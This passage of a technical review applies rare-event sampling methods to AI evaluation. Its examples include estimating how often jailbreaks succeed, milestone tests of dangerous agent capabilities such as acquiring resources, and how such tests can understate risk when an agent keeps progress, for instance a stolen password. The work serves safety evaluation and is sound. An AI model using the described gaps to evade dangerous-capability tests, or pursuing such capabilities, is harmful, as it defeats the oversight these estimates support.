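3. Change the random numbers behind these prompts slightly to make 900 new ones. Accept a change only if the response is still above the level, using a rule that otherwise keeps the original distribution of prompts.
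4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target length.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the levels were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and the target was 6,000. Each of the three levels contributes a factor of 0.1, and about 23% of the last set reached the target, so the probability is 0.1³ × 0.23, or 0.00023. The estimate took 3,700 responses. Direct sampling with the same number would produce about one success on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.013.

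The distribution of the random numbers is known exactly, and the user can change any of them at any time. RareTrap can therefore revise every part of a prompt, including the beginning, which the cut-and-rewrite method rarely changes. But it needs a complete response to evaluate each change, because it never restarts a response in the middle.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and RareTrap's average over five runs agreed with direct sampling in all of them. They claim accuracy only within the range of probabilities that those comparisons covered. They also stress that the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and do not predict what happens in ordinary use. Changing the small model that builds the prompts changed some results by a factor of up to 100.

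Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, applied similar stages to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safety training should prevent. Their progress coordinate uses a safety classifier's internal representations to measure how close a response is to known failures. A coordinate that had worked well for images gave an average error of 57% on text, and a better one reduced this to 2.6%. The reference probabilities were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% error shows only that the estimates agree with the reference within that uncertainty.

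The events in this test were rare mainly because Wang and colleagues multiplied the attacks' success rate, which was 5% to 25%, by the assumed share of attackers among all users, for example one in 1,000. The method also needs labelled examples of successful jailbreaks to calibrate its estimates. When the researchers switched to a different type of attack, the old calibration gave an error of about 42%, and they had to recalibrate to reduce it to 3%.

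They also prove a limit on overestimation that holds even if the user stops the calculation early. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, if the estimates at each level do not tend to be too high. There is no such limit on underestimation, which is the more dangerous error for someone who wants to show that a model is safe.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting inside the network

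Adaptive multilevel splitting, the relative of forward flux sampling discussed at the start, sets its levels as it runs by discarding the least advanced samples and copying the others. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied it to the numbers inside a network instead of to text, to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. The progress coordinate was the target token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens, which is negative until the target ranks first.

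The models were small, with one, two or four layers, and the target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Earlier researchers had measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs per type of text. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Splitting inside the network avoided most of these failures, because the network's internal values vary continuously and are easy to change by small amounts.

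However, the method relies on an approximate formula for how those numbers are distributed when the model processes real text. The stages may therefore lead to internal states that no text would produce, or miss some that real text does produce. More samples cannot correct this error. Forward flux sampling and weighted ensemble avoid it because they only continue states the system has reached by itself.

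Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depended on how they scored the errors. Their own method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method scored best because it tended to overestimate.

### What single responses leave untested

None of these methods was tested on the main difficulties of a long task. A single response to a fixed prompt involves no files or running programs. Any piece of text can also be scored for toxicity or readability, whereas in many tasks the only score is whether the agent has succeeded, which is known only at the end. The exponential bias does not work with such a two-valued score.

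The problem of unchanged beginnings is worse in longer runs. In a run of 1,000 steps, a random cut would affect the tenth step only about 1% of the time, so a poor plan at the start could persist through almost the whole calculation.

The test on toxic stories also used 14,336 walkers for each estimate, which is practical for a model of 33 million parameters but not for an agent that takes hours per run. The best bins required access to the model's internal representations, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. For evaluators without that access, the researchers suggest using the score alone, but on the toxic stories this was less efficient than direct sampling.

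## Milestone tests of AI agents seen as forward flux sampling

A milestone test divides an agent's task into milestones, intermediate results that the agent has to reach in a fixed order, and measures the success rate for each. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) introduced the method for tasks that an agent almost never finishes in one go, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. The milestones for setting up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, were downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address.

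As Højmark and colleagues describe the procedure, the evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed all the earlier ones. In the 2024 study, a solution written by a person supplied these starting points. The evaluator counts how often the agent completes the next milestone and multiplies the results:

P(task) = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(last, given all the earlier ones)

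Forward flux sampling multiplies stage probabilities, as milestone tests of AI agents do. In the agent tests, the initial flux drops out because every attempt at the task starts from the same prompt and environment.

### Forty failures and a bound of 1 in 2,700

Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, on tasks including "Implement paper", which had four milestones. The test used ten runs from a prepared state at each milestone. Both models failed all forty runs without help from a human expert. The evaluation tried expert help separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

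Multiplying four observed success rates of zero gives zero, which can't be the right answer, so Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at each milestone. After ten failures at a milestone, the average success rate, weighted by probability, is 1/12, and four such averages multiply to about 1 in 21,000. They reported an upper limit, below 1 in 2,700, that the true rate has a 97.5% probability of not exceeding, given these starting assumptions.

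An evaluator who ran the whole task each time would need about 10,000 attempts, all failures, to reach the same limit. The milestone method needed forty runs, each covering a quarter of the task. Almost all of this reduction comes from assuming that a successful agent must pass all four milestones in order, and that the success rates measured from prepared states also hold for the states an agent reaches by itself.

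### Prepared states in place of stored ones

Forward flux sampling would have stopped at the first milestone of "Implement paper", because no run succeeded and there would have been no stored state from which to start the second stage. By the same Bayesian calculation, ten failures at the first milestone put the success rate for the task below about 28%, which is hardly informative. The milestone method could continue because a person had written the later starting points.

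| | Forward flux sampling | Milestone method of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each stage | States that earlier runs reached | A state the evaluator prepared |
| If no run passes a stage | The calculation ends with an estimate of zero | Testing continues at the next milestone |
| Complete successful runs | The user recovers them by tracing runs back | None |
| Skipped stages | The user places interfaces so that no run can skip one | The method assumes that no successful run skips one |

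As with the genetic switch, states stored from real runs reflect a mixture of good and bad histories. A prepared state replaces that mixture with a single history, usually a tidy one. The evaluator must also decide how much of the budget is left in a prepared state. An agent that reaches the third milestone with two messages left is in a much worse position than one with twenty, and the evaluator can learn which is typical only from the agent's own runs.

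For the same reason, a milestone test with prepared states does not produce a path ensemble. A successful run at the second milestone starts from a state the evaluator prepared, so it can't be joined to a successful run at the first to show what a complete run would look like.

An agent may also skip milestones. Allen and colleagues require every trajectory to cross each interface in turn, which is easy to check when the interfaces are values of a numerical coordinate. But a milestone describes one way of doing the task, and an agent may find another. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the resulting error, just as it doesn't when a coordinate jumps.

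### Ten tasks with known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that involved running Python code, working in a terminal and solving logic and maths problems. They chose tasks that were easy enough for direct sampling to provide a reference and highly sequential, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. Each task had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo the other four, with 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone.

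When a run passed a milestone, the researchers saved its text and how many of its 30 allowed messages remained. Each run at the next milestone continued from one of these saved runs, chosen at random, rather than from a prepared state. This is direct forward flux sampling, with milestones as the interfaces.

The full runs were graded in two ways. Under idealised grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in the right order, and the correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table's figures are percentages, and the upper limit is the top of the milestone method's 97.5% interval.

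| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Full runs, idealised grading | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
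| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 |

Nine of the ten true rates fell inside the intervals under idealised grading, which enforces the method's assumptions, but seven of the ten were above the intervals under outcome grading.

The "true" rates are themselves estimates, each from only 100 runs. For the marathon and Collatz tasks, the "true" rate exceeds the upper limit by less than two percentage points, while its standard error is about four. The evidence for a real bias comes mainly from the scavenger hunt, the freon problem and the food sales, where the gaps are 10 to 31 points.

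In the scavenger hunt, the agent had to open a series of folders, each containing a puzzle that led to the next. It reached the correct final answer in 79 runs, but in 33 of these it had not submitted every milestone correctly and in order. An agent could miss a milestone because it solved a step and forgot to submit it, or because it guessed the output of a long program without running it. In one problem, the agent worked in marathons per hour, while the evaluators expected kilometres per hour. In one task, a step had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier step could still guess that one correctly one time in 12.

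The milestone method counts none of these successes, so its estimate is too low even when it measures every stage correctly. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be larger in realistic work. Someone debugging a large codebase can often choose which of several bugs to fix first, and any fixed order of milestones would exclude most ways to succeed.

They also prove that milestones, like the stages of forward flux sampling, reduce the variance of the estimate when the assumptions hold. If the agent passes each of two milestones with probability 1/20, the variance with 100 runs per milestone is less than a ninth of the variance with 100 full runs. But lower variance can make a biased result more misleading, because it narrows the interval around the wrong value.

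### Seven poor starting points

Under idealised grading, the milestone estimate missed the full-run success rate on just one task, the agent script, which was also the only task in the set with a low success rate. The agent had to modify a program, run it and modify it again in response to the output. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions were poor. The second stage started from these seven, and the combined estimate was 0.1%, compared with 1% for the full runs.

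The reference estimate is based on a single success. If the true rate were 0.3%, the top of the milestone interval, 100 full runs would have a 26% chance of producing at least one success, so the disagreement may be due to chance.

Here, 100 runs also shared only seven starting points, although Allen and colleagues advise storing as many as possible. The Bayesian interval does not include the extra error this causes, because it treats the runs at a milestone as independent trials with the same success rate.

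The researchers then repeated the second stage from a human-written solution, and the estimate for the whole task rose to 4.3%. Since about 7% of runs had passed the first milestone, the agent must have passed the second in more than half of the runs that began from the human solution, compared with between 1% and 2% of those that began from its own solutions. The milestone, model and instructions were the same, and only the quality of the earlier work differed. In other early trials, human-written starting points lowered the estimate.

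### Histories with and without mistakes

Prepared states usually lack the mistakes often found in states an agent reaches itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters, using a task that required no planning. The researchers gave a model a list of common words, each with a number. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers could replace the model's earlier answers with a history containing any chosen share of errors, then check whether the model got the next addition right.

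Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Some of the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they also got worse when it contained errors. A test that started such a model from a clean record would overestimate how well it continues from its own record.

The effect does not apply to every model. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer in it was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes. Another possible reason is that the models no longer had access to their reasoning from earlier turns. An evaluator would have to measure this error for each model, since a correction calculated for one could be wrong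 for another.

Agents that use tools in longer exchanges provide weaker evidence. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on customer-support conversations. When each turn started from a correct history, the models chose an acceptable next action in 41% to 55% of cases. When they had to continue from their own earlier turns, the best model completed 8 of the 77 workflows that required tools, another completed 3, and the other two completed none. No workflow was fully successful under a second check that also looked for policy breaches and missing information.

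Multiplying the success rates of individual decisions explains most of this large contrast. A typical conversation had six decisions, and a model with a 0.55 probability of getting each one right gets all six right less than 3% of the time. Completing 10% of the workflows is no worse than that, although the two tests used different standards and the workflow test allowed retries. The results of Laskar and colleagues show that success on single turns is a poor guide to success on whole tasks, but not how much the models' own mistakes lowered their later success rates, which the experiment on running totals did measure.

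### Two errors that nearly cancel

The bias from prepared states and the bias from skipped milestones can have opposite signs. Suppose a task has one intermediate milestone, which the agent passes in 10% of its runs. In 20% of the runs that pass, it has done clean work and finishes the task with a probability of 0.5. In the other 80%, it has left mistakes behind and finishes with a probability of only 0.05. The probability of success by this route is

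0.1 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.014

In another 3% of all runs, the agent finishes the task without passing the milestone, so the true success rate is 0.014 + 0.03 = 0.044.

An evaluator who prepares a clean starting point for the second stage will measure 0.5 there and estimate 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This is only 14% too high, but the other rows of the table show that the close agreement is accidental. A comparison with full runs here would seem to confirm the method.

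| Start of the second stage | Routes included | Estimate | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared clean state | Through the milestone | 0.050 | 1.1 times too high |
| The agent's own states | Through the milestone | 0.014 | 3.1 times too low |
| Prepared clean state | All | 0.080 | 1.8 times too high |
| The agent's own states | All | 0.044 | Correct |

Correcting only one of the two errors makes the estimate worse. An evaluator who switches to the agent's own states, as Højmark and colleagues did, would replace a good estimate with a bad one and might conclude that the prepared state was the better choice.

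The cancellation also depends on the agent and task. If a change to the environment closed the second route, the true rate would fall to 0.014 while the estimate stayed at 0.05, which is 3.6 times too high. If a more inventive agent used that route in 20% of its runs, the true rate would be 0.214 and the same test's estimate would be less than a quarter of that.

Using states that the agent reached itself brings back the problem of hidden variables. If ten of 100 runs pass the milestone, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of the ten contains clean work. The estimate for the route through the milestone would then be 0.005, almost three times too low. With a few hundred full runs, the evaluator could find both errors by reading the successes and noting which had passed the milestone. If the agent succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, those runs would almost certainly include no successes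 to check.

### What a failed attempt erases

An evaluator may also want to know how likely an agent is to succeed over many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues studied this for tests like "Implement paper", in which every run fails. They call this result a clean sheet and ask how many attempts an agent could make, given a clean sheet, with less than a 1% chance of completing the task at least once. Here, an attempt is one try at one milestone.

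The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it must pass all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a sequence can end at the fourth attempt, the fifth, and so on up to the last, which makes B − 3 possibilities. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

(B − 3) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the success rate at one milestone. If all four rates equal p, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which drops to 2.5% at p = 0.088. Higher rates are implausible at 97.5% confidence, and unequal rates that fit the record equally well have a smaller product. The product is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006, and the bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

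This count slightly overstates the risk because a new sequence cannot start in the middle of another one. An exact computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts.

If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. At a rate of 0.088 per attempt, its chance of finishing is 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same forty failures support a 1% limit for only ten attempts. An agent with these rates would have a chance above 99.9% of completing the task within 169 attempts.

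More testing helps far less in the second case. The next table shows how many attempts are covered, using the simple bound for the agent that starts over.

| Failures at each of the four milestones | Agent starts over after a failure | Agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Many tasks fall between these extremes, with checkpoints that save progress at some milestones. Let a be the number of segments between checkpoints that the agent would still rarely complete within its B attempts, and K the number of milestones in those segments. For a small permitted risk ε, the number of failures an evaluator must collect is roughly

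3.7 × (Bᵃ / (a! × ε))^(1/K)

at 97.5% confidence. To keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a task with four milestones, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failures if the agent always starts over and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. The most efficient test divides the runs equally among the milestones in the hard segments and spends almost none on segments that the agent would nearly always complete within the budget.

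An evaluation normally restores a clean copy of the environment after each run, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt in real use. An agent trying to break into a network, for example, may still have a password it stole the day before. An evaluator who assumed that every failure erased such progress could claim safety for 169 attempts when the record supported that claim for only ten.

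### The assumption that the tests leave unchecked

These certificates are valid only if the agent in use behaves like the chain of milestones in the model. It must not be able to skip a milestone or reach the goal another way, and its chance of passing the next milestone must never exceed the rate measured from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this link between test and use the transport assumption and stress that the test does not check it.

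The assumption fails if chance events early in a run affect its success at later stages. Suppose that in 10% of runs the agent finds a plan that makes every step succeed, and that without the plan every step fails. The agent then completes the task in 10% of its runs, but an evaluator who tests two milestones with fresh runs from prepared states will measure 10% at each and multiply them to get 1%. Forward flux sampling would give the correct estimate, 0.1 × 1 = 10%, if the stored states included the plan, because every run that passed the first milestone would have the plan and so would pass the second.

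On "Implement paper", forty failures in forty fresh runs are compatible with the agent having a good plan in up to 8.8% of runs. If one such plan carried the agent through all four milestones, the largest plausible success rate for a complete run would be 8.8%, instead of the 0.006% calculated by treating the milestones as independent.

An evaluator can check part of the assumption by starting some runs from states the agent reached itself and comparing the success rates, as the researchers did with the agent script. This check requires some runs to pass the milestone, and none did on "Implement paper". Comparing averages is also not enough for the certificates, which need a limit that holds after every history. In the example with two errors, the agent's own states had an average success rate of 0.14 at the second stage, but one in five of them had a success rate of 0.5, so a certificate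 based on the average would be invalid.

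## Estimating whether an agent finishes a long task in time

Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program within 200 steps, where a step is one message from the model together with the output of any tools it calls. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the evaluator can copy and restore. Its four milestones are reproducing the fault, finding the right file, finding the cause, and writing a repair that passes the visible tests. The repair must then pass a hidden set of tests. In this hypothetical example, each of the five stages (the four milestones and the hidden tests) has a success probability of about 0.1, so the agent completes the task about once in 100,000 attempts.

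### A probability in place of a rate

A rate constant k gives the chance of success by time t as roughly kt, but only if t is much longer than a successful crossing takes. Becker, Allen and ten Wolde (2012), in *Non-Stationary Forward Flux Sampling*, measured the difference for the exclusive genetic switch described earlier, starting every simulation from the same configuration in state A. The average wait for a flip was about 1.07 million time units. For times above 250, the probability of finding the switch in state B was close to

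(t − 129)/1,070,000

because the switch needs time to get across. With a deadline of 1,000 units, the rate constant alone would overestimate the chance of a flip by 15%. With a deadline of 300, it would overestimate it by 75%.

The evaluator wants the probability that a run completes the task by step 200. A rate per step would mean very little, because a successful repair may use most of the 200 steps.

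The committor changes too. Let q(x, s) be the probability of success from a state x of the record and sandbox with s steps left. With no steps left, q is 1 if the repair works and 0 otherwise. Before that,

q(x, s) = average of q(y, s − 1) over the possible next states y

The evaluator must therefore save the step count along with everything else needed to restore the run exactly. If the prompt tells the agent how many steps remain, the count also affects what the agent does.

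*TreeHCA* (2026), which presents a way to train agents on branching runs, uses the same quantity in another form. It defines the probability of success given the whole history of a run, which includes how many turns the agent has taken.

### Early and late arrivals

Suppose that 30% of the runs that reach the last milestone arrive early and finish with a probability of 0.3. The other 70% arrive late and finish with a probability of only 0.01. The probability of finishing from this milestone is

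0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.097

If a test resets the clock at the milestone, every run continues as if it had arrived early. The resulting estimate is 0.3, which is 3.1 times too high. If the agent got a new 200-step allowance for each of the five stages, it could use up to 1,000 steps on a task limited to 200.

Giving every run the average number of remaining steps wouldn't fix this. If runs that arrive early have 100 steps left, runs that arrive late have 10, and the average is 37, the chance of finishing in 37 steps could be almost anything between 0.01 and 0.3.

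Early arrivals account for 93% of the successes, so the estimate depends heavily on how many early arrivals the evaluator saves. If the evaluator saves ten arrivals, there is a 3% chance that none is early, and random variation in the number of early ones alone gives the estimate a relative error of 43%.

Treating the two groups separately reduces the error. If the evaluator knows each group's share accurately, launching 50 runs from each group gives a relative error of 22%, compared with 31% when drawing 100 starting points at random.

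### Methods that follow progress and time

Ordinary forward flux sampling gives the right average here if every saved state keeps its own step count. However, 70% of its runs from the last milestone would start from late arrivals, which almost never finish. In his commentary *Nonequilibrium Rare-Event Sampling*, Mike Allen considers the method poorly suited to explicitly time-dependent problems because its partial trajectories take different lengths of time.

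Non-stationary forward flux sampling divides progress and time into a grid. In one version, it works as follows:

1. Start a run with a weight of 1.
2. When a run of weight w reaches a new level of progress, add w to a running total for that level and period of time. Divide the total by the number of runs started from the beginning so far, and call the result j.
3. Replace the run with w/j copies on average, each with a weight of j. If w/j is not a whole number, choose at random between the whole numbers on either side.
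4. Continue all the copies to the deadline, then start another run from the beginning.

If a run with weight 0.02 reaches a cell of the grid where j is 0.008, it is split into two or three copies with equal probability, each with weight 0.008. Their expected total weight is 2.5 × 0.008 = 0.02. A run that arrives there with weight 0.002 survives with probability 0.25 and then has weight 0.008. Early and late arrivals fall in different cells, so the method gives both groups about the same number of runs even if one is much rarer.

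At first, j is a poor estimate, and this can cause bursts of closely related copies with tiny weights. Becker and colleagues controlled these bursts by neither copying nor pruning trajectories whose weights fell outside a chosen range. Their estimate of the average wait for the genetic switch agreed with an earlier measurement of 1.06 million time units, although each simulated trajectory lasted only 1,000.

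The switch also received brief pulses of a molecule that destroys protein A, all with the same total strength. Flips were most likely when the pulse lasted about one time unit. Longer pulses were too weak, and shorter ones ended before the switch could respond. A single rate constant can't describe a limited period in which flips are more likely.

Berryman and Schilling (2010), in *Sampling Rare Events in Non-Equilibrium and Non-Stationary Systems*, took a different approach, in which every stretch of simulation has the same duration. After each stretch, the method adjusts the number of new runs from each bin, aiming for a fixed number that move forward:

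new number = old number × [1 + γ × (target/observed − 1)], rounded up

Here γ controls how quickly the number of runs changes. If 20 runs left a bin and four moved forward, against a target of ten, then γ = 0.5 gives 35 runs next time. The method picks their starting points in proportion to weight. In a bin full of dead ends, the number of runs can grow out of control, so Berryman and Schilling recommend a limit. Without one, an evaluator could use up the budget on runs where the agent is stuck on a wrong diagnosis.

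Becker and colleagues describe this approach as relying on a simplified process without memory. Berryman and Schilling had already written that they don't assume the process is memoryless, but they warned that their table of movements between bins misses correlations that last longer than one stretch. An agent's early decisions can affect its whole run, so an evaluator should add up the weights of actual runs instead of multiplying entries in such a table.

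Weighted ensemble without recycling also suits a deadline, because all its walkers have the same number of steps left at each check.

### Running each method on the repair task

The table shows how an evaluator could apply the three main methods. These designs are proposals, and the last row describes what researchers have tried.

| | Forward flux sampling | Weighted ensemble | Transition path sampling |
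|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator saves | The state and step count at each first arrival at a milestone | The state and weight of every run, every 20 steps | Successful runs, with a restorable state at each step |
| When runs are copied | After a stage ends | At each check, in bins with too few runs | At a random step of a successful run |
| What the evaluator counts | The share of trial runs that reach the next milestone by step 200 | The weight of runs that succeed by step 200 | The share of sampled runs that meet a stricter condition |
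| Result | The success probability and linked successful runs | The success probability and weighted successful runs | Successful runs, with a probability only after extra stages |
| Trials on agents | Højmark and colleagues' milestone test from saved runs | Suggested, but apparently not tried | Apparently not tried |

With forward flux sampling, one set of trial runs would start from states in which the agent has reproduced the fault, and a trial would succeed if the agent found the right file. The next set would start from the states reached by the successful trials, and so on. Unlike a molecule, a failing agent doesn't return to state A early, so most failed trials would continue until they ran out of steps.

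With weighted ensemble, the evaluator could start 200 runs together, each with a weight of 0.005. Suppose two have reproduced the fault by step 20. If there are two occupied bins and each holds 100 runs, the evaluator replaces these two runs with 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.0001, and reduces the other 198 to 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.0099. The evaluator repeats this every 20 steps and, at the end, adds up the weights of the successful runs.

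The same calculation gives the probability of success by any earlier step. But if the agent knows its step limit, those probabilities may not hold under a shorter limit, because the agent might work differently.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent and its environment together from checkpoints, as all these designs require, so that the agent can undo its mistakes. It takes earlier outputs from a log instead of generating them again.

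*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) comes closer to a rare-event calculation. The system saves the conversation, the agent, its tools and the simulated user before each user turn, then restarts from a saved point with a different user reply. It chooses replies to make the conversations diverge, so the share of failures does not estimate how often they would occur naturally. It also restores the original random seed, which fixes the sequence of random choices, whereas a rare-event calculation would need a new seed for each copy.

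### Finding a first success

Transition path sampling must start from a successful run. The evaluator cuts this run at one step and continues it from there, as in the experiment on children's stories, and keeps the new run if it also succeeds by step 200. The evaluator can choose the cut from all 200 permitted steps and leave the run unchanged if it ended before the chosen step. Every step is then equally likely to be chosen in every run, so the acceptance rule needs no correction for run length.

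On the repair task, direct sampling would take 100,000 attempts on average to produce the first success. A small number of runs can also miss successes on much easier tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Two modified versions then made 664 runs on those 83 tasks, and ten runs succeeded, across seven tasks. The study attributes these successes to the extra attempts, not to the changes in the agent. Eight failures therefore don't show that a task is impossible, but the other 76 tasks remained unsolved after 16 runs each.

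An evaluator could get a first success by giving the agent a hint or by using a stronger model, then remove the help and start sampling. The agent must have some chance of producing such a run unaided. Cutting a run and continuing it from that point rarely changes its beginning, so a plan that came from the hint or the stronger model could remain in the sampled runs for a long time and make the sample unrepresentative.

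Estimating the probability also requires a series of increasingly strict conditions, which can be made by shortening the deadline. Suppose 5% of directly sampled runs succeed within 800 steps. Path sampling among those successes shows that 10% finish within 400 steps, and a second round shows that 10% of these finish within 200. The probability of success within 200 steps is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005. This works only if the agent doesn't know the deadline and extra time greatly improves its chances.

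### Agentic Monte Carlo

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large trial of copying and dropping agent runs, though it aimed to improve an agent's results without changing the underlying model, rather than to estimate its chance of success. The team ran 15 copies of the agent side by side and resampled them at set steps, copying promising runs and dropping poor ones. A second, smaller model estimated the future reward of each unfinished run. At the end, the team kept the run with the highest reward.

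The tests used three simulated environments. In WebShop, an agent has up to ten steps to buy a product that fits a description. SciWorld involves school science experiments, and TextCraft involves making items from recipes, each with a limit of 20 steps. The table gives the average score of the best of 15 runs. The "prompted judge" was a language model that rated each run without special training.

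| Environment | Agent's model | Separate runs | Resampling with a prompted judge | Resampling with a trained estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.640 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.506 | 0.597 |
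| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.790 |

The trained estimate improved the score in eight of the nine cases. The exception was GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, where the model already did well and resampling lowered its score. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1's runs were too short and too similar to provide good training data, so the method sometimes dropped promising runs.

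The best time to resample was step 6 in WebShop, steps 4 and 12 in SciWorld, and step 4 in TextCraft. Resampling more often did not reliably help, and in WebShop resampling had to happen early enough to leave the agent time to complete the purchase.

The method's share of successful runs does not estimate how often the agent naturally succeeds, because the method gives all runs equal weight after each resampling. An evaluator could correct this by tracking how strongly resampling favoured each run. Suppose four equally weighted runs get scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the method draws four new runs in proportion to these scores. The last run gets 2.5 copies on average. If each copy carries a weight of 0.25 × 2/5 = 0.1, where 2 is the average score, the copies' expected total weight is 0.25, the same as the original run's.

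A rare-event version would also need to favor promising runs much more strongly. In the researchers' analysis of a task with a single yes-or-no reward, a run with success probability p gets a score proportional to 1 + 1.72p. Runs with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1 would get 1.002 and 1.17. The second run is 100 times more likely to succeed, but it would hardly receive more copies than the first.

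### Choosing a progress coordinate

Milestones are the simplest coordinate, but they are weak predictors of what comes next. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) tested agents on 180 tasks that required them to reach one or more stops. Gemini reached the first stop in 70.0% of tasks and Sol in 67.8%, but Gemini then failed in 43.3% of all tasks and Sol in only 23.9%. Of the runs that reached the first stop, 38% of Gemini's and 65% of Sol's therefore succeeded. Runs of a single agent can also differ in their chance of success after reaching the same milestone.

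A finer measure of progress, such as the share of automatic checks passed, may not help near the end. *FACET* (2026) reports that in a set of terminal tasks, runs passed 89.40% of individual checks, but only 20.94% of runs passed all of them. Many failed runs were therefore close to success by this measure. But if the last check depends on a design decision made much earlier, a run that passes nine of ten checks may have no realistic chance of passing the tenth.

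A judge's score can account for such things without access to the model's internals. But the prompted judges in the table above gave little or no benefit in most cases, and a judge may miss the mistake that will cause the run to fail. The judge should also see the number of steps left, because a nearly finished repair is much less likely to be completed in time at step 199 than at step 150.

The agent's internal representations, which helped with the toxic stories, might be more informative than its text, but an evaluator would need access to them.

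A fitted committor, like the trained estimate in Agentic Monte Carlo, would be the best coordinate if it were accurate. Hwang and colleagues trained theirs on about 1,400 runs in WebShop and 1,100 in SciWorld. They ran each training task several times and used only the best run, which makes success look more likely than it is. If an agent succeeds in 10% of runs, the best of three succeeds about 27% of the time. The estimate may still rank runs well enough for resampling, but it isn't a reliable probability of success.

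At first, the repair task would have no complete successes to train on. An evaluator could begin with the milestones reached and the number of steps left, then fit a model to predict which saved states lead to the next milestone. A poor fit would make the weighted ensemble estimate less precise but would not bias it.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

An evaluator could avoid much of this work if success on short tasks predicted success on long ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule of this kind. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its success rate on a task of length t is

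S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

If a task were a long chain of small subtasks, all equally risky per minute, and the agent could not recover from failure, doubling the task's length would square the success rate.

Ord tested the idea on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those data, the task length at 50% success was 59 minutes. The rule predicts 19 minutes at 80% success, and METR's estimate was 15, which is within the margin of error.

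In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the failure rate probably falls during a task. A new analysis had fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k)

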